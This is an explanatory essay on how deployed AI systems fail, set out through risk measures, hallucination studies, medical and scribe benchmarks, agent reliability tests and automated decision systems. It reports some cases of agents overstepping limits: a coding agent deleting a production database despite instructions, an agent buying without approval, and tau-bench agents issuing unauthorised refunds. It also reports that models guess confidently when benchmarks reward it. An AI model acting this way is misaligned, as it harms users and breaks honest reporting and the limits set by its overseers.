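# Frequent minor errors and rare severe failures in deployed AI systems

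## Error rate, severity and the measures that combine them

The harm an AI system does depends on how often it fails and how much damage each failure causes. Some systems make frequent errors that do little harm. A translation app, for example, may garble one sentence in twenty, but its users need only take a second look. Other systems run for months without a fault and then do something irreversible, such as deleting a company's only copy of its accounts. One product can do both: a chatbot may get trivia wrong every day and, very rarely, give advice that leads to a death. Most of the measures now applied to AI come from engineers, insurers and statisticians, who were measuring similar risks long before AI. Which of two systems looks more dangerous can depend on the measure chosen.

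### Errors, failures and harms

An error is an output, decision or action that is wrong by a stated standard, whether or not it harms anyone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the standard should cover how a system works as well as the result. They count a right answer reached through an unauthorised action as a failure, and consider it proper for a system to decline to answer when it has too little evidence.

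A failure is an error, or a chain of errors, that keeps the system from doing its job. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines failure more broadly as any underperformance against the intended function, so a slow reply might qualify. Two published failure rates may therefore differ only because they are based on different definitions of failure.

Harm is a separate event from failure. In *R-BED*, a proposed and still unvalidated method for deciding whether to deploy a system, Srivastava (2026) points out that a safeguard can stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and that harm can occur without any failure, through misuse or when the system works as intended. Severity is the size of the harm, given that an error has occurred. A severe failure is one whose harm is large or irreversible.

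Exposure is the number of outputs, decisions or people that an error can affect. A count of failures is of little use without it. Pan and colleagues examined 479 "disengagements", moments when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, from four companies' road tests in California between 2017 and 2019. The companies rank differently by raw count than by count per mile driven. With enough exposure, even rare failures happen often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that language models answer billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-ten-million chance per query would happen about a hundred times daily.

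The chance to catch an error before it causes harm depends on the kind of system. A generative system produces open-ended content such as text, code or images. The user of an email-drafting assistant, for example, can usually read the draft before sending it. An agent is a generative system that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as files, browsers or databases. A customer-service agent may read a complaint, look up the order and pay a refund, so it can pay out money by mistake before anyone has checked its work. An automated decision system uses a rule or a model to sort, score or decide cases about people, as a bank's software does when it scores loan applications. A wrong score looks just like a right one, and the applicant seldom sees how it was produced.

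### Expected loss

Many product-safety standards go back to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Expected loss is the probability of an error times its average cost, summed over all uses:

E[L] = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

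Here pᵢ is the probability of an error at use i, and cᵢ is the average cost of an error at that use. If p and c are the same for all n uses, the sum equals n × p × c.

Srivastava splits the cost term again, into the chance that an error gets past the safeguards and the average harm when it does. Suppose a refund agent errs in 2% of cases, a check stops nine errors in ten, and those that get past it cost $40 on average. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $40, or 8 cents a case. The split is useful because each number requires different evidence. Ordinary testing measures the error rate, deliberately induced failures show how often the check works, and records of actual damage give the average loss.

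Two hypothetical systems each produce a million outputs a year. In system A, 5% of outputs are wrong, and each error costs $2. In system B, each output has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, which is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × $2 for A and 1,000,000 × 0.0000001 × $1,000,000 for B.

A's losses vary much less from year to year than B's. If outputs fail independently, A's yearly number of errors has a variance of n × p × (1 − p) = 47,500 and a standard deviation of about 218 errors, or $436. B averages 0.1 failures a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.316, or about $316,000 at $1 million per failure. The chance that B has no failures in a year is (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 90%. One failure occurs in about 9% of years, and two or more in about 0.5%. An operator who runs both for a year will probably conclude that A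 is a nuisance and B is flawless, but a year without failures puts only a loose upper bound on B's failure rate.

The independence assumption flatters A as well: where errors share a cause, its losses swing much more widely than $436.

### Bad years and heavy tails

Anyone who has to pay for the losses needs to know how large they can be in a bad year. One measure is a high quantile of yearly loss, known in finance as value at risk. The 99% quantile is the smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 99 years out of 100. Another measure is the average loss in the worst years, known as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR).

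| Yearly loss | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation | about $436 | about $316,000 |
| 90% quantile | about $100,600 | $0 |
| Average over the worst 10% of years | about $100,800 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% quantile | about $101,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | about $101,200 | about $1,480,000 |

At the 90% level B's quantile is zero, so that measure alone shows no loss for B. Anyone who can choose the level can hide a rare failure this way. Expected shortfall, here the average loss over the worst tenth of years, is harder to manipulate. All of B's losses fall within that tenth, so its expected shortfall is $100,000 divided by 0.1, or $1 million. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies the same measure to language-model workflows, with runs in place of years, because a workflow may answer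 most runs correctly but occasionally produce a severe numerical error. The drawback is the computation required, since each run takes several model calls and most runs never come near the states that produce the worst outcomes.

The table still makes B look more predictable than it may be, because it fixes the loss from each failure at exactly $1,000,000. Real losses vary, and some distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance that a failure of B costs more than x dollars is (333,333/x)^1.5 for any x above $333,333. The average cost of a failure is still $1,000,000 and the expected yearly loss is still $100,000, but the variance is now infinite. About 81% of failures cost less than the average, so an operator who estimates the average from a single failure will usually underestimate it. The costliest 1% of failures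 account for about 22% of the expected loss.

Pan and colleagues state that heavy-tailed severity is common in agents, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see the worst failures becoming more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. This evidence is only suggestive, because lawsuits are allegations and use of these systems grew enormously over the same years. As incidents accumulate, the worst one tends to be more severe even if the underlying distribution hasn't changed.

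### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

Organisations often lack the numbers to calculate these measures and instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the assessor usually divides each axis into three to eight bands, and each cell shows a priority, often by colour.

A risk matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the highest frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible and the ten-pound spill as marginal or critical, so the weekly leak gets higher priority. Yet the hourly spills add up to 52.5 pounds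 a week, more than five times as much.

Better bands would fix that example, but every grid puts some smaller risks in higher cells than some larger ones. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Points of equal risk, where likelihood times severity is constant, form a downward-sloping curve, and cell borders cannot follow it because they are only horizontal or vertical. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the source of the theorem, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%.

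A risk matrix performs worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Consider a matrix with four cells, where likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. Hazards low on both axes are rated low risk, and those high on only one are rated medium. If every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity, a hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.065 and is rated medium, while one with 0.375 on both axes has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so a manager would do better to prioritize at random than to follow the matrix.

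Systems A and B are related in this way. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army grid that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4 and weights them 0.4 and 0.6. A, which is almost certain to err but does negligible harm each time, scores 2.6. B, which almost never fails but fails catastrophically, scores 2.8, and both cells are yellow. But if the assessor considers a year instead of a single output, B's chance of failing is nearly 10%, "unlikely" seems the fairer label, and the score rises to 3.2, which is orange, even though B itself has not changed. A's error rate could rise from 5% to 50%, and its losses to a million dollars a year, without changing its score.

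Grids and scores of this kind are now used in AI governance. In its appendices, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) crosses levels of harm with levels of likelihood a factor of ten apart, which at least keeps very different likelihoods in separate bands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64. Krisper's criticism of older engineering scores also applies to this one. Ranks give only an order, so their product has no clear meaning, and being able to detect a hazard does not make it smaller. Detection does reduce the loss when it comes early enough for someone to act, but that reduction should be counted in the probability that an error leads to harm, which can be tested.

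Risk matrices can work better in practice than Cox's argument suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the argument on twelve infection hazards from blood transfusion in Canada, whose frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix put none of the real hazards in the wrong order, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added points generated from a fitted curve. They would use the matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them. That seems right for a first sorting of hazards, but the matrix doesn't help in choosing between A and B.

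### Low stakes and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when no handful of decisions makes much difference, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. A long period here is much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The rest of the problem, which he calls handling catastrophes, covers high-stakes settings, in which a few decisions can do irreversible damage before anyone corrects the system.

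He argues that in a low-stakes setting, developers can train a system on the decisions that actually arise and need not foresee the tricky ones. When conditions change, the system does badly until the developers retrain it on the new cases. Because each decision matters little, this period of poor performance does little harm overall.

In the formal version, let ρ be the most that one output can change the value of the final outcome, k the delay between a decision and the system's retraining on it, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of an ideally behaved system by at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision tends to zero. This guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Systems A and B each produce about 2,740 outputs a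 day. With daily retraining, A could lose at most about $5,500 before correction, and B about $2.7 billion.

Christiano acknowledges that the √T bound can be proved for convex loss functions, which neural networks do not have, and that he relies on a heuristic argument that something similar holds for them. He also acknowledges assuming at first that someone can compute how good each output was.

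That second assumption fails for small errors that no one corrects. Suppose A's errors are wrong entries in customer records, and each entry costs $2 a year until it is fixed. If staff fix every entry within a year, ten years of errors cost $1 million. If nobody fixes any, the annual cost rises from $100,000 in the first year to $200,000 in the second and $300,000 in the third, and the ten-year total is $5.5 million. The errors are no larger, but the delay k is longer because an error that nobody notices never enters the retraining data. ρk is then no longer small, so A is outside the low-stakes setting as Christiano defines it, even though each error costs only $2 a year.

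He saw the danger himself, writing that even in a world whose safeguards make every large change slow, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans cannot understand. One reader who later reviewed the post thought existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem. If so, they have solved it only for errors that somebody can recognise, and the size of an error does not reliably indicate whether anybody will recognise it.

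### Adding small harms to large ones

Fifty thousand losses of $2 have the same expected loss as a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million. Whether they are equally bad depends partly on who bears the loss.

The case for a single scale starts with finite budgets. A firm that spends its safety money on B rather than A has implicitly compared the two. Refusing to add risks together also tends to hurt people with small losses. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which lists as a limitation of matrices that users cannot add several low risks up to a medium one. The small fuel leak escapes attention for much the same reason. For anyone who can pool risks, actual losses are also close to the average. An insurer with 10,000 independent copies of B expects to pay $1 billion a year, with a standard deviation of only about $32 million.

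That reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect many policies at once.

A firm that owns one copy of B cannot pool its risk. If it holds $500,000 in reserve and can meet A's costs out of revenue, A will never ruin it, but B has about a 63% chance of doing so within ten years. Wall argues more generally that the size of a risk depends on how much the decision maker minds each outcome, as well as on the outcomes and their probabilities. A firm with ordinary human preferences may still prefer B, even though B could ruin it. Wall models these preferences with the prospect function, a curve from psychology on which each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the last. With the exponent he uses for losses, 0.7, B's rare large loss counts only about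 half as much as A's steady small ones, leaving aside how people distort probabilities.

A more serious objection concerns harms that money cannot repay. Fifty thousand people who each lose $2 can be repaid or can absorb the loss, but nobody can compensate a person killed by a system's advice. Many people hold that no number of trivial losses adds up to a death. A single scale is incompatible with this view, since any finite price on a life equals some number of $2 errors. Defenders can reply that societies routinely accept small risks of death for small conveniences, for example when they set speed limits. This reply is persuasive when the risk is spread thinly and those who bear it share the benefit, but much less so when one group gets the convenience and another suffers the deaths. Srivastava declines to convert non-monetary harms into prices and would not let any business benefit override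 an outright prohibition. The Ministry of Defence's guidance is more permissive and allows one matrix for different kinds of loss, provided that they can all be suitably expressed in common terms such as money.

Whether to add harms together should depend on whether they can be repaired. When losses are financial and someone can pool and repay them, adding them up is right, and refusing to do so mostly hides small harms. For other losses, a separate limit on the worst outcome protects people better than an exchange rate between harms. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) makes a similar split for insurance, with private cover for the ordinary harms that agents cause and a public or pooled layer for systemic shocks.

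Even with a defensible scale, likelihood and severity still have to be estimated. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that nobody can estimate either with confidence for many emerging AI risks, because the historical record is thin and the models keep changing. This is a bigger problem for B than for A. Checking 10,000 outputs is enough to estimate A's yearly loss to within about $9,000, at 95% confidence. B's failure doesn't occur in most years, so an estimate of its rate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would put its expected loss anywhere between $10,000 and $1 million.

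## How often generative systems err, and what harm follows

System A's 5% error rate was hypothetical; measured rates for real generative systems run from under 2% to more than 60%. The systems differ, but much of that range comes from what researchers count as one error and how strictly they grade. The harm per error varies even more, from a wrong birthday that nobody acts on to advice that leaves a serious illness untreated.

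### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into a judge of this kind by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. A false statement above the threshold is also one that the model is fairly likely to produce, so a poor judge must be a poor writer.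 If each question has V valid responses and E wrong ones, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. δ is the gap between the probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the probability of those statements in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

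A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, V/E, is about 0.005. If a model with negligible δ misjudges 20% of birthday statements, it must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

Models mostly misjudge facts that follow no pattern. Spelling follows rules, so spelling errors disappear as models improve, but a stranger's date of birth can't be worked out from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such arbitrary facts after pretraining should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

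Other errors go away with a better model. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counts reliably.

The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

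OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The last three rows below follow from its figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
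| Average score, no penalty for errors | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score, errors cost one point | −0.04 | −0.51 |

The older o4-mini ranks higher when only accuracy is scored, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

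The first half of this account is a theorem, and the second is an argument from incentives. The survey of benchmarks shows what they reward, but not how much hallucination in finished models comes from developers trying to earn those rewards. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. The other is that human raters, whose preferences guide much post-training, like answers that agree with them.

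Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They are right, but few people would use such a system. The practical question is how often a model should decline to answer. Their scoring rule does not penalize declining, which is reasonable for trivia but not for medicine, where a missing recommendation can do as much damage as a wrong one.

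### Counting claims or counting answers

SimpleQA was also the basis of a widely reported test of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The start-up Oumi examined 4,326 searches on behalf of the New York Times in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026).

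Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software ran each search, captured the overview and collected the passages the overview cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the cited passages. HallOumi++ could do this only where the software found the exact passages, which left 1,609 overviews from the Gemini 3 round, containing 4,876 claims.

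About 9% of these overviews gave a wrong answer, and about 33% of their individual claims lacked support in the cited sources. 61% of the overviews failed a stricter standard that required a correct answer and support for every claim. This figure is the highest because an overview makes about three claims on average, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 61% figure doesn't measure how many claims are false. But a reader who follows the links often cannot confirm what the overview says. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

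Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for, and that Google preferred a smaller, fact-checked version it had made. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. The similar scores largely address the first objection but not the second, since the smaller set draws on the same unusual questions. Oumi also has a commercial interest in tools that detect hallucinations, and Webb mentions a hand check of its detector on only 25 accurate overviews. The 91% is best read as a result for difficult factual questions, and accuracy on everyday searches could be quite different.

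Search Engine Land notes that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and infers that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would give about 51 million wrong answers. But this calculation holds only if every search produces an AI overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

Error rates are higher for news questions, partly because graders count more kinds of problems. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, journalists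 asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Developers have since replaced the versions tested in both studies. The later study's 20% is the fairest of its figures to compare with Oumi's 9%, because the 45% also includes answers that got the facts right but cited the wrong source or left out context.

### Medical advice graded by severity

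None of these rates separates trivial errors from dangerous ones. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a medical benchmark that does. Its 100 core cases come from real questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means taking it could. Scores nearer the middle mean milder harm, and 4 to 6 count as uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it as severe.

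A study of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering used automated testing in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. A medical model trained to withhold advice when unsure would make fewer false statements, but it could leave patients worse off if it withheld advice too often.

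The percentages measure potential harm, assuming a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added without being told. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general-purpose models, so some of the gaps probably came from brevity rather than missing knowledge. A busy doctor still cannot easily tell when a list lacks its most important item.

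The grading seems sound. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. AI judges do much worse when they assign harm scores without such a detailed checklist. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' absolute scores agreed hardly better than chance, at 0.04 on a similar scale. It also cites a physician-led evaluation that found unsafe answers in 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions. That falls within NOHARM's range, although the questions and the standard of harm differed.

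### Medical notes and the strictness of the grader

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors and proposed 13,678 candidates. The 5,898 that passed a filter for importance went to two further AI reviewers, which were told to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of notes contained at least one.

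The researchers then had the same model review a fifth of the notes again under a lenient instruction. The share of candidate errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the same sampled notes counted as containing an error.

The strict figure is probably an undercount. A physician co-author reviewed nine rejected candidates, picked from those the reviewers had rated important, and judged all nine to be genuine errors. Few of the reported errors are false alarms, since the same physician upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind check and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, the scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied some names and dates in normal use. The rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

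Omissions are especially hard to count automatically. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes one review prompt that has an AI judge check the places where a note's wording differs from the transcript, so the judge may never consider a fact that the note leaves out.

The error rate here also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by vendor-affiliated researchers in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If sentences fail independently, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853^30), which is close to the figure of one note in three. The two studies counted different kinds of error, so the match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a vendor and a critic could both describe the same product accurately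 with very different numbers.

Human notes also contain errors. In another vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. The 11-percentage-point difference is a better measure of the effect of adopting an AI scribe than the 31% rate, although the vendor was evaluating its own product.

### Agents that break rules

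*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) tested AI agents on two benchmarks. The agents were built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a test database. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

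The team ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made a fifth of the tool calls fail. After each task the agent rated its own confidence. The team calculated twelve metrics from these runs, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If an agent attempts a task five times, it scores 1 for succeeding every time or failing every time, but only 0.04 for succeeding three times. The measure is designed to exclude whether the agent is any good. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its operator can keep those tasks away from it, which isn't possible when it fails at random.

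Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents recovered well from tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when a user phrased the same request differently. The newer models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it had not become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This matters because users with reliable confidence scores would need to check only the low-confidence answers.

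Safety has two metrics of its own. For both, an AI judge, GPT-4o, read the record of each run. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule. The τ-bench rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong payments, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who pressed for exceptions. Harm severity looks only at tasks with a violation. Each gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the metric is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder harm. The two combine into

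safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

The product is an expected loss per task, with the worst possible violation set at 1.

Suppose one agent commits seven low-severity violations in 100 tasks, and another commits three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation. Their losses are 7 × 0.25 and 3 × 0.25 + 1, both 1.75, so both have a safety score of 0.9825. A deleted database counts as much as four trivial errors. Real harms can differ by far more than a factor of four, and system B's failure cost 500,000 times as much as one of A's errors. The weights are adequate for comparing agents whose violations are alike, but they barely distinguish an agent that makes small mistakes from one that occasionally causes someone ruinous harm.

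The most recent frontier models broke markedly fewer rules than their predecessors, and most violations were of low to moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model. High-severity violations were rare, but with only 26 tasks, they had few chances to appear.

The judge's scale was harsher than the published categories. The judge scored errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. For the harm metric, the researchers reclassified scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium and scores from 1.5 to 5.5 as low. A leak that the judge rated high therefore got a weight of 0.5, which partly explains why the errors appear mild. The fall in violations is more reliable because compliance doesn't depend on the weights, although it still depends on the judge.

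Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and leave safety out. They regard safety violations as a tail phenomenon, in which the rare worst cases matter most and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.7, including safety would raise its average to 0.77. They prefer to treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit. That is the right choice, but it means the overall score does not measure severe failures, and anyone who ranks agents by that score alone will miss them.

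They also list failures of real products, including a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. They conclude that their metrics could have revealed each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they made that judgement after the failures and did not test the products.

### False beliefs, wasted work and faulty records

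Most errors by generative systems do little harm because people notice them or don't act on them. The harmful ones usually begin when someone believes a false statement. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling to a family funeral that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the claim because its policy ruled out refunds after travel, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The error came to light because it lost the customer money and he was willing to pursue it. A reader who gets a wrong date from an AI Overview will probably never find out, and the mistake will rarely do them any harm.

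Wasted work is more common and less likely to appear in records of harm. A programmer who spends an hour on a faulty suggestion, or a lawyer who looks for a case that doesn't exist, loses time even if the final product is correct. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verifying outputs, was the most frequent concern about AI. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a person usually approves the code before it takes effect. That review limits the damage but adds to the time spent using the tool.

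Errors in records are worse than their size suggests because other people later rely on the record. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. No examination could have taken place by telephone, but the next doctor to read the note would take the description as fact. The researchers also found a treatment recorded as given even though the clinician had explicitly withdrawn it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of 428 comments from 279 physicians, gives similar examples from practice, including wrong immunisation records and invented diagnoses. These comments confirm that the errors also occur outside test recordings, but they cannot establish a rate because nobody knows how many errors the physicians missed or did not mention.

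### Users in crisis

OpenAI (2025) estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had put its weekly users at about 800 million the same month, so the estimate corresponds to roughly 1.2 million people a week.

The weekly estimate of 1.2 million users is sensitive to small errors because the condition is so rare. If the method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The estimate could also be too low, since people may plan suicide without saying anything explicit to a chatbot. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that small differences in method could change the figures significantly. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give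 a yearly total, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

The 0.15% figure measures how many users are in distress, not how many the system harms. Any service with 800 million users will have many who were suicidal before they opened it. The conversation may help some of them, leave some unaffected, and make others worse off. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often the system responds badly to these users and how often a bad response changes what happens to them. A fair account would also include the people whom a good response helped.

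OpenAI has published evidence only on the first of these. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 model gave responses that met the company's standard in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million gives an estimate of 108,000 bad responses a week. That estimate could be far too high, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and the model may fail much less often in ordinary ones. A response that falls short of the standard also does not necessarily harm anyone.

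The improvement from 77% to 91% is good evidence that inadequate responses became less common on hard cases, but weak evidence about the worst outcomes. As a hypothetical example, if the system contributed to a death for one in 100,000 of these users each week, there would be about 12 deaths a week. A test of 1,000 conversations with the same failure rate would have only about a 1% chance of including even one.

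## How automated decision systems err, and what harm follows

People can often ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but they can't ignore a benefits agency that wrongly accuses them of fraud, because the agency will stop payments and collect money whether or not they agree. An automated decision system can therefore do serious harm at an error rate that would be tolerable in a translation app. Two government systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, did serious harm for years with software much simpler than a language model.

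### From record to appeal

Software that looks for benefit fraud usually applies a fixed rule or a statistical model to records, such as the earnings a claimant declared and the wages an employer reported for the same person. A model produces a score, and the agency chooses a threshold above which it treats a claim as suspect. The agency then asks a member of staff to look at the file, sends a letter or demands money back. The claimant can appeal.

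A mistake can enter at any of these steps. An employer may give the wrong dates, or the rule may handle correct dates wrongly. A letter may go to an old address, so the claimant learns of the decision only after the appeal deadline has passed. Fixed rules have thresholds too. A program that flags even the smallest mismatch between two records has a threshold of zero.

A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. How many flags are wrong depends on the quality of the system and on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are fraudulent.

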